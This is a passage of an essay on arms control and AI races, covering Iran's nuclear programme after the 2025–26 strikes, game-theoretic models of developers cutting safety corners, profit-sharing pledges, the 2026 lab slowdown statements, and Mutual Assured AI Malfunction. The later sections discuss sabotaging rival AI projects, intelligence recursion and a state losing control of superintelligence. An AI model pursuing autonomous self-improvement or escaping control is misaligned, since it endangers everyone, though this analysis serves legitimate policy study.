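In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but the European signatories completed the snapback of UN sanctions that same month. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. The next day the board passed a resolution demanding that Iran fully account for its uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

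American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, advised on inspections. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive. To the extent that it was aimed at a bomb Iran did not yet have, it was preventive. Trump also said he wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so fear of a bomb explains only part of the war.

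Ceasefires in April and June did not last. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reported that by June the United States and Iran were discussing enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and short-notice inspections. The 2015 agreement had settled versions of all four.

### The uranium and the inspectors in December 2026

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In March 2026 he estimated that a little over 200 kg of it was underground at Isfahan. Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the rest is, or whether Iran has moved any since. In February the agency reported that satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the tunnel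 entrances at Isfahan.

Since the war began, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and again in September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and is of little use for making a bomb. Inspectors have never seen the new Isfahan plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting in November that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

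Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on the programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. Western governments call this stonewalling. They cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Both positions have some merit. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping its opponents uncertain, but it also faces the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector who confirms where the uranium is also tells Iran's enemies where to strike.

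The IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council five times, hoping for cooperation, according to the joint American and European statement *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran in September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). More UN pressure is unlikely to follow quickly, because China and Russia do not accept that the old sanctions are back in force. Like Iran, they say the UN resolution behind the 2015 agreement expired in October 2025.

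Talks between Washington and Tehran have stalled over Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Iran says it will not send the uranium abroad, the International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported in November. Iran did send its uranium abroad in 2015, and had little left to bargain with when the United States withdrew from the deal. The uranium is now Iran's main source of leverage, and also the strongest reason to attack it again. In early December Iran warned of a new war and complained that all its negotiations with the United States had ended in war, according to Stephen's *‘All negotiations with the US have ended up with war’*.

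How far the bombing set Iran back depends on what is measured. In May 2026 the Miami Herald reported that American intelligence still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. That estimate had not changed since the strikes of 2025, despite two further months of war, partly because most of the new targets were conventional forces. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, thought the attacks had achieved more. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarises the institute's finding that they had wrecked important facilities and killed people with the skills to build a bomb. Such losses would slow the work of turning uranium into a weapon, but they would do less to stop Iran from enriching the uranium further if it can reach the material and still has enough centrifuges. Some centrifuges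 probably survived.

### What Israel's attack on Iraq did to Iraq's programme

Whether Iran will now try harder to get a bomb depends partly on what its new leaders want, and there is no good evidence on that yet. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* argued in 2025 that the attack might make a bomb more attractive as a deterrent against another attack. The closest precedent is Iraq, where historians can consult records and interview the scientists.

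On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, concludes that before the attack Iraq was exploring its options but had no organised programme to build a weapon, and that Saddam Hussein started one in secret afterwards. An earlier study by Dan Reiter reports that the nuclear effort grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to about 7,000. For years many people had treated the attack as a clear success, because Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

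The attack did force Iraq onto a slower path. Iraq could no longer get plutonium from the reactor, so it tried to enrich uranium, which proved difficult and wasteful. But foreign intelligence services missed most of this work. Braut-Hegghammer found that by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb, and that only defeat in the Gulf War and years of intrusive inspections ended the effort.

It is hard to know what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Hal Brands and David Palkki, working from captured recordings and documents, found that he had talked before 1981 of wanting nuclear weapons to hold off Israel while Arab armies fought a conventional war. If so, the attack may have sped up a programme that Iraq would have started anyway, and driven it into secrecy. Attacks do not always have this effect. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known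 to have tried again, though its government soon had a civil war to fight.

A second attempt would be easier for Iran than it was for Iraq, which in 1981 had to learn how to enrich uranium almost from nothing. Iran has been enriching uranium for twenty years. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen, November 2026) reported that Iran was raising the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent. That may be a bargaining threat, but without inspectors, outsiders would have trouble telling whether Iran had decided to do it.

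### What produced the agreement, and what ended it

Pressure may well have brought Iran to the table in 2013, as its supporters say. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by more than half in two years, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency promising to get them lifted. But pressure had not stopped the programme, which grew from fewer than 200 centrifuges running in 2003 to about 19,000 installed ten years later. In 2005 Iran had offered the Europeans a plan that would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges, and they refused because they wanted none. The final agreement allowed twice that many, with much better inspections. It became possible only once the United States accepted, in secret talks in Oman, that Iran would keep enriching uranium.

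After the United States left the agreement in 2018, it imposed even heavier sanctions, and sabotage did more visible damage than before. Iran responded by expanding enrichment and allowing fewer inspections. Pressure seems to have worked in 2013 because Iran could expect relief if it made concessions, but it was much less confident of that after the American withdrawal. There is even less evidence that sabotage helped produce the agreement. At best, it gave sanctions and diplomacy more time and discouraged Israel from attacking in the meantime.

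Every approach only delayed the programme, including the agreement, whose limits had expiry dates. It is more useful to compare the approaches by what the other side knew during the delay. From 2016 until 2019 Iran was at least a year from having material for a bomb, and inspectors could confirm this every month. In 2026 Iran may be a year from a bomb, but this is an intelligence estimate about uranium that nobody outside the country has seen since June 2025. A government that fears the worst could conclude from such an estimate either that Iran is close to a bomb or that it is not.

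The best explanation for why the agreement ended when it did is that neither side could bind its successors. Iran was keeping to the deal when the United States, under a new president, broke it. Ratification would have made leaving harder but probably not impossible, since the United States left the ABM Treaty even though the Senate had approved it. Iran could not bind its future governments either, which is why the expiry dates alarmed Israel and many Americans. The agreement might have lasted longer if it had given Iran more to lose in 2031 or the United States more to lose in 2018. For example, Iran could have kept part of its stockpile in a neutral country, to be returned if the United States reimposed sanctions. But this would have shortened the warning time that made the agreement acceptable in Washington, so it is far from clear that Obama could have won support for it.

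### A strong coalition and a weaker state

Israel and the United States could bomb Iran because it had no nuclear weapons and, by 2025, weak air defences. The United States had had nuclear weapons since 1945 and Israel is widely believed to have had them since the 1960s, so neither was racing Iran to develop them. The agreement therefore limited only Iran, which received money and trade in exchange. An agreement between two rivals racing towards the same technology would have to limit both.

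Even so, the 2026 war hurt the attackers more than one would have expected after the 2025 strikes. Iran fired missiles across the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. By November the Pentagon put American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion. A nuclear power could do far more damage in retaliation, which should make an open attack on its AI programme much less tempting than an attack on Iran's nuclear programme.

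The same protection may not extend to sabotage. Iran usually responded to sabotage by enriching more uranium, and seldom used force that its opponents found hard to bear. A nuclear-armed country that lost a data centre to an unexplained explosion would have many more ways to retaliate, and its rival could not be sure which it would choose.

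## Agreements among AI developers to share the prize

Governments negotiated the agreements on battleships, missiles and uranium, but private companies do most of the work on advanced AI. These companies compete for profit and influence over the technology, and one that fears losing may skimp on safety to save time. Several proposals would leave the losers better off by giving them a share of the prize or a role in the winning project.

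### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of such a race. It works as follows:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by taking risks. The larger μ is, the more skill counts.
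- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

The letter e stands for enmity, which is how bad it is for a team when another team wins. When e is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

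In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s. If one team lowers its s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Lowering s stops being worthwhile when se/μ equals 1/n, so each team settles on s = μ/(en), or on full safety (s = 1) if that exceeds 1.

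When there are two teams and μ and enmity are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases where μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
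| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Extra teams usually increase it, because a team that doesn't expect to win has little to lose by taking risks. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five.

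In the model, the race is more dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The leader then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. If it is 0.2 ahead of the next team and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

This seems to count against verification, which most arms control depends on. But in the model, the harm comes from knowing how capable rivals are, while a safety agreement mainly needs to reveal what precautions they take. Inspectors who reported only on precautions might reassure each team without telling it how close the race was. In practice the two are hard to separate, because testing a system's safeguards also reveals what it can do.

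Han, Pereira and Lenaerts pointed out in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that teams in this model cannot adapt over time, and that nobody rewards or punishes them. The model also omits everyone outside the race, although a disaster could harm them too.

### Paying the loser

The formula gives a rough idea of how much sharing the prize could reduce the risk. The two teams with a 50 per cent chance of disaster have an enmity of 1. If the winner must give the loser a quarter of the prize, the loser gets a third as much as the winner, so enmity falls to two-thirds and the risk falls to 25 per cent. If the winner must give up a third of the prize, the risk falls to zero.

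Sharing profits may be less effective when developers are hostile to each other. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, attributes much of the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, to a deep schism between them. A company that thinks its rival would handle superintelligence badly will not be much reassured by receiving a third of the profits.

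### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

One team could also stop racing and join another, which would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

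If rivals had believed this promise, a project close to success could have taken its time, knowing that OpenAI would not overtake it. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the project was safe enough and how likely it was to succeed, which gave it wide discretion to keep competing if it preferred to. The Charter also did not explain what would happen if two rivals qualified at once.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without mentioning the clause. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) noted the omission at the time. In the closest passage, Altman wrote only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other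 AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He gave no trigger and did not promise that OpenAI would stop competing. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work. OpenAI has not said in either document that the old promise is void, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI developers to share a large part of any extreme future profits from AI with society. The rate can rise in brackets, like an income tax. Suppose a company owes nothing on the first $100 billion of its annual profit, 10 per cent of the next $900 billion, and 50 per cent of anything above $1 trillion. If it makes $2 trillion, it pays $590 billion ($90 billion plus $500 billion), or about 30 per cent of its profit.

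Whether this would slow a race depends partly on who gets the money. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, taking part of the prize from the winner and giving it to outsiders has no effect on the race, because the winner has less to gain by rushing but also less to lose if a disaster destroys the prize. The pledge makes the race safer if the losing teams also benefit from the payments, or if a disaster would cost a team more than the prize itself.

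A company that is far from making such profits gives up little by signing, so signatures should be fairly easy to collect. Enforcement would be harder because the commitment problem arises again, with payment due only once the signatory has become one of the most powerful organisations in the world. Everyone would notice if the company in the example stopped paying, but it would save $590 billion a year and could spend some of that on resisting the courts. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) notes that the clause would need substantial new legal arrangements.

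A company can abandon a limit it sets for itself. OpenAI once capped what its shareholders could earn, partly so that they would not push it to release something catastrophically dangerous. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company has since restructured into a for-profit and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

### Punishing only those who break a pledge

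Han and his co-authors proposed a different approach using ordinary contracts. Developers could choose whether to promise to work safely, and would face punishment only if they broke that promise.

In their model, two developers race for a prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer. Working unsafely is free and s times as fast, but a developer that wins this way loses everything with probability p. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, there are three possibilities:

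- When p is below 33 per cent, both developers do better on average if both take the risk.
- When p is between 33 and 78 per cent, both would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to take the risk.
- When p is above 78 per cent, developers choose to be careful anyway.

Intervention is needed only in the middle range. A regulator that punishes all risk-taking will also suppress it in the low range, where developers gain from it. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know p in advance, which is rarely possible with a new technology.

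In the model, a pledge takes effect only if both developers sign it. If a developer signs and then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution can slow it down, though the rival loses some speed by doing so. Nobody punishes a developer that refuses to sign, but it cannot exploit most careful rivals, because they work safely only when the other side has signed too.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. Pledges did better than general punishment in two situations. When the risk was low and punishment slowed the punisher a little and the punished developer a lot, pledges left developers free to move fast. When the risk was in the middle range and punishing a cheat slowed both sides equally, pledges led to less unsafe work than general punishment did, though some cheats survived. Pledges made little difference when the risk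 was high, since developers were careful under either system.

The model counts only what the developers gain and lose, which weakens the argument against general punishment. If p is 20 per cent, two careless developers earn about 1.2 times as much as two careful ones. But if an accident also does other people harm worth more than two-thirds of the prize, society would be better off if both developers were careful. For a technology that might kill a great many people, the range in which haste is harmless could be very small. The developers in the model also learn by watching who succeeds, which may be impossible in a race that happens only once.

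### One AI with two owners

Rivals who built a single AI together would have no reason to race each other. They would first have to agree on what it should do, and they might disagree about facts as well as aims. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what an efficient agreement between such owners looks like. An agreement is efficient if no other plan would be better for one owner, by that owner's own estimate, without being worse for the other.

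In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole at 30 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27 (90 per cent of 30). Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

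Critch and Russell proved that under every efficient plan, the AI starts with a weight for each owner's interests and, whenever it observes something, multiplies each weight by the probability that owner had assigned to that observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought a red cake was nine times as likely as Bob did, then Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's once the AI sees that the cake is red. The weights stay fixed only if the owners agree about what the AI will see.

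Small disagreements can have large effects over time. Suppose one owner repeatedly gives a 60 per cent chance to events that the other gives a 40 per cent chance. Each time such an event happens, the first owner's weight relative to the second's grows by half. After ten in a row, that relative weight is about 58 times what it was at the start.

Each owner accepts the plan in advance because each expects to be proved right, which is also why the plan is likely to cause trouble later. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would do better to break the agreement and demand half. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their plan works only if the owners are willing to honour it after their bets are settled. They also assume that the owners do not interfere with the AI once it is running, and leave dropping that assumption to later work.

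If the owners are two countries, the one that loses the bet might have soldiers around the data centre. The countries could choose a less efficient plan that is easier to keep. If the robot followed the bet half the time and cut the cake in half otherwise, Alice and Bob would each expect 23.5 before the bet was settled, and the loser would still expect 10 afterwards. Stafford and Trager's pact, in which a leading state shares technology with its rival, avoids joint control but leaves one side permanently behind.

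### What the laboratories offered in 2026

No leading developers have agreed to own an AI jointly, but in September 2026 several of their chief executives said that the industry should slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, began the discussion, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed almost at once and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is another competitor, posted "Dario is right". *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind also agreed and that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

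Anthropic and OpenAI made firm commitments about inspection but not about the speed of development. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators offices, access badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei hoped that the laboratories would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the American government and other democracies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his view that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. But this was still a proposal, and neither he nor Altman named a speed that his company would keep to if the others did.

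Even mutual inspection proved difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a deal to test each other's models, but it collapsed after reaching the contracts stage. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, describes this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That probably goes too far, because independent evaluators can check a laboratory's precautions without handing its secrets directly to a competitor. The September commitments may therefore succeed where the deal failed.

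A pledge to slow down would be easier to break than the naval treaties were. The companies would keep their staff, their chips and their most advanced models, and could return to full speed within days. Evaluators working inside a company might notice a breach quickly, but only if they could see all of its training runs.

### Competition law and shareholders

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Companies that agree with each other to improve their products more slowly may be breaking the law, whatever their reasons. Amodei therefore asked the American government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

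On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. They claim that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their case rests almost entirely on public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

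The suit may fail, but it shows why it is awkward for a company to say "we will slow down if you do." A company that slows down alone has made no agreement, but it cannot be sure that others will follow. The conditional promise gives that assurance, but a plaintiff would cite it as proof of collusion. Constantin reports that European law is no easier to satisfy, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

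Critics doubt that the companies should get a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. Churchill's proposed naval holidays raised the same suspicion, since a pause usually suits whoever is ahead. Amodei's concern may still be genuine, but his rivals have reason to ask for terms that let them catch up.

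Shareholders add to the pressure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Karpf, was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Curry (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* that OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026 because of its safety concerns. That decision gave OpenAI more freedom to slow down, but it also gave Anthropic more opportunity to raise money first.

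A law could remove several of these obstacles. Companies would not need to agree among themselves, and their managers could tell shareholders that they had no choice. Even the consumers who sued say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. But an American law would not bind developers in China, and the White House has been reluctant to slow American companies for fear that they would lose their lead.

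## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring a race by the threat of sabotage

A pledge among American companies or an American law would not restrain a rival country. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the fear of sabotage could, even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off that the ABM Treaty helped to preserve.

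### The argument for MAIM

A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than others could respond to them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a promise to use this power peacefully would not help, since American assurances would not comfort Russia, for example. The leading country might also lose control of its system, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument by its three authors, calls a project to build superintelligence a national security emergency for rivals, who might threaten sabotage rather than give up power.

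Rivals could probably carry out that threat. Developing the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and most laboratories guard their secrets poorly. Sabotage could begin with covert interference, then escalate to larger cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a bid for dominance before it succeeds has little to gain from trying. If every leading country reasons this way, they all hold back and none has to attack.

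Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney noted in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, a gap that hardly amounts to American dominance. A defender of MAIM agreed, in a comment on their essay, that countries would have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap was sure to stay small. But if AI speeds up research, a six-month lead could come to mean a far larger difference in what the two countries' systems can do.

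Wildeford and Delaney also complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. It is both, since its defenders predict that states will want to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whatever anyone advises, and recommend measures to make the results less chaotic.

### When the threat holds a rival back

In the worked example of countries A and B, if A's project succeeds, A can claim 930 of the later prize of 1,000 and leave B with 70. If neither pulls ahead, they can each get 500. Stopping the project is therefore worth 430 to B. If sabotage works four times in five, attempting it is worth 344 on average, so B will carry out its threat of sabotage unless it expects to lose more than that from A's retaliation.

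A also has to decide whether to press on. If it does, it has a one in five chance of getting 930, and otherwise it gets 500 minus the damage from sabotage. On average it gets 586 minus four-fifths of the damage, so A does better to hold back only if successful sabotage would do more than about 108 in damage. If sabotage works only half the time, the damage has to exceed 430.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a country, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar point in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might avoid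 the riskiest methods, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. This is a weaker claim, because it describes only a delay, which is what sabotage achieved in Iran. A delay helps B only if B uses the time to catch up or to negotiate.

### What the rivals would agree on

MAIM does not strictly need a treaty, but "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends several kinds of cooperation. One is to agree on which AI projects would justify sabotage. A has a reason to hold back only if B then leaves it alone. Suppose A would lose 150 if sabotaged, so that pressing on is worth 466 to A and holding back is worth 500. If B mistook ordinary work for a bid for dominance and sabotaged it more than about 28 per cent of the time, A would do better by pressing on. If both sides agreed to treat an intelligence recursion as the limit, A would know which projects were safe from attack.

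B would also make fewer mistakes if each side were open about what it is training. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Coe and Vaynman found that rivals often refuse inspections because inspections show an attacker where to strike. Under MAIM, each side would accept that exposure.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments state in advance how their response would escalate. B's threat is believable only if B would lose less by carrying it out than the 344 it stands to gain. B could lose far more than that by launching a missile strike on a nuclear power, so A might ignore a threat to launch one. A would be more likely to believe a threat of minor disruption, followed by something slightly worse if A carried on. If A knew the steps beforehand, it would also be less likely to mistake a first warning for the start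 of a war.

Finally, countries would build data centres far from cities. B could then destroy one without killing many civilians, and would expect milder retaliation. This makes the threat more believable, but B would also have less to lose from attacking by mistake.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) analyse a similar arrangement that they call "Threat of Sabotage". They think its stability depends on how well countries can see each other's projects, how easily they can disrupt them, and how long a country would need to secretly exceed the permitted level of AI (the breakout time). Rivals must be able to detect and stop a violation within that time.

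Agreements could help with each of these. Countries could start tracking all AI chips before anyone had hidden many, and ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped battleships in the 1920s. But if a country already had AI that could automate research, its breakout time might be short even with little compute. The country might then have to delete that AI, which Barnett and Scher think would be difficult to verify.

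Laboratories would also have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but open enough for a rival government to watch and disrupt them. Repeated sabotage might stop working as each side repaired its weaknesses. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like, and a later proposal for mutually assured compute destruction addresses that question. They rate the risk of war under Threat of Sabotage as high and prefer an internationally coordinated halt. They also point out that both the United States and China might still rush to build dangerous systems for economic reasons, even if the two countries stopped fearing each other.

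### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could follow each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Each can count the other's chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, at many laboratories with several sites each, so spies might not keep up. What they did learn could help their own country's developers catch up, which would give each government a strong reason to shut the other's spies out, or to feed them false information that made its own programme look less advanced.

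Overestimating or underestimating the threat from a rival's AI program could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for dominance and attack. If American spies missed an important new design, China might reach superintelligence unopposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM, and that their proposals for openness would help. They are right about the source of the danger, but a government committed to sabotage will act on bad information more often than one that is not, so MAIM could still make matters worse if the openness came late or not at all.

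Critics also doubt that rivals could agree on what should trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough trigger. They add that a threat can work without an exact limit. For example, American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

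The comparison with power grids offers limited reassurance because the incentives differ. In peacetime, a country gains little by damaging another's power grid, so it has no reason to approach the limit. But it gains a great deal by making its AI slightly better, and it can hand over its research to AI gradually. Rendall and colleagues think that using AI agents to write code for AI development may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If they are right, whether a country had crossed a limit on fully autonomous research would depend on how much work people still did inside its laboratories, which satellites cannot photograph.

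Abecassis also worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years according to most projections. For a faster recursion, they propose using the same inspections to enforce earlier limits with a wider margin of safety.

### Why an unknown deadline rewards striking early

Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that once a country reached superintelligence, it could probably block any later attack. The threat of sabotage therefore works only until that point, and nobody knows when it will come. Nuclear threats have no such time limit, because a country with missiles on submarines can wait until it is certain that it is under attack and still retaliate. A country that waits for certainty about a rival's AI may lose its chance to act.

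Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is making a bid for dominance, and expects to know for certain in a month. As before, sabotage works 80% of the time. B can sabotage now and risk attacking something harmless, or wait and sabotage only if the danger is real. B prefers to sabotage now if a month's delay is likely enough to be too late. The table shows that threshold and the value of each choice to B.

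| Cost to B of A's retaliation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, if waiting is safe | B acts now if the chance of being too late is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 122 | 147 | 17% |
| 100 | 72 | 122 | 41% |
| 150 | 22 | 97 | 77% |

B would always wait if it could do so safely. Because it doesn't know the deadline, it attacks while there is still a 50% chance that A's project is harmless. The table also shows the drawback of giving B less to lose from sabotage. Remote data centres and mild first steps make B's threat more believable, but they also make B more willing to act on a suspicion.

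A can foresee all this, so it may hurry to get past the point where B could stop it, or attack B first. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side strikes because it expects the other to, much like Fearon's two gunslingers. In their RAND commentary, Rehman, Mazarr and their colleague Karl Mueller warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Agreements can weaken this pressure by making it safer to wait. If earlier limits and longer breakout times cut the risk from a month's delay to 5 per cent, B would wait in all three cases. MAIM therefore needs its cooperative measures more than its proponents suggest when they describe a minimal version without treaties. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to lead governments to adopt such measures, since few would open their data centres to inspection without a strong reason. They may be right, but the threat would be at its least stable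 until governments agreed.

### Whether a nuclear power would carry out the threat

The victim of sabotage might retaliate, which could deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a dangerous project before it could harm them. They call this pre-emption, though much of it would be preventive in the older terminology. They also say the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. This reply only partly addresses Wildeford and Delaney's objection, which concerns retaliation by the victim. Hendrycks and Khoja credit a vague nuclear threat with protecting the American power grid, and the same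 threat might protect American data centres.

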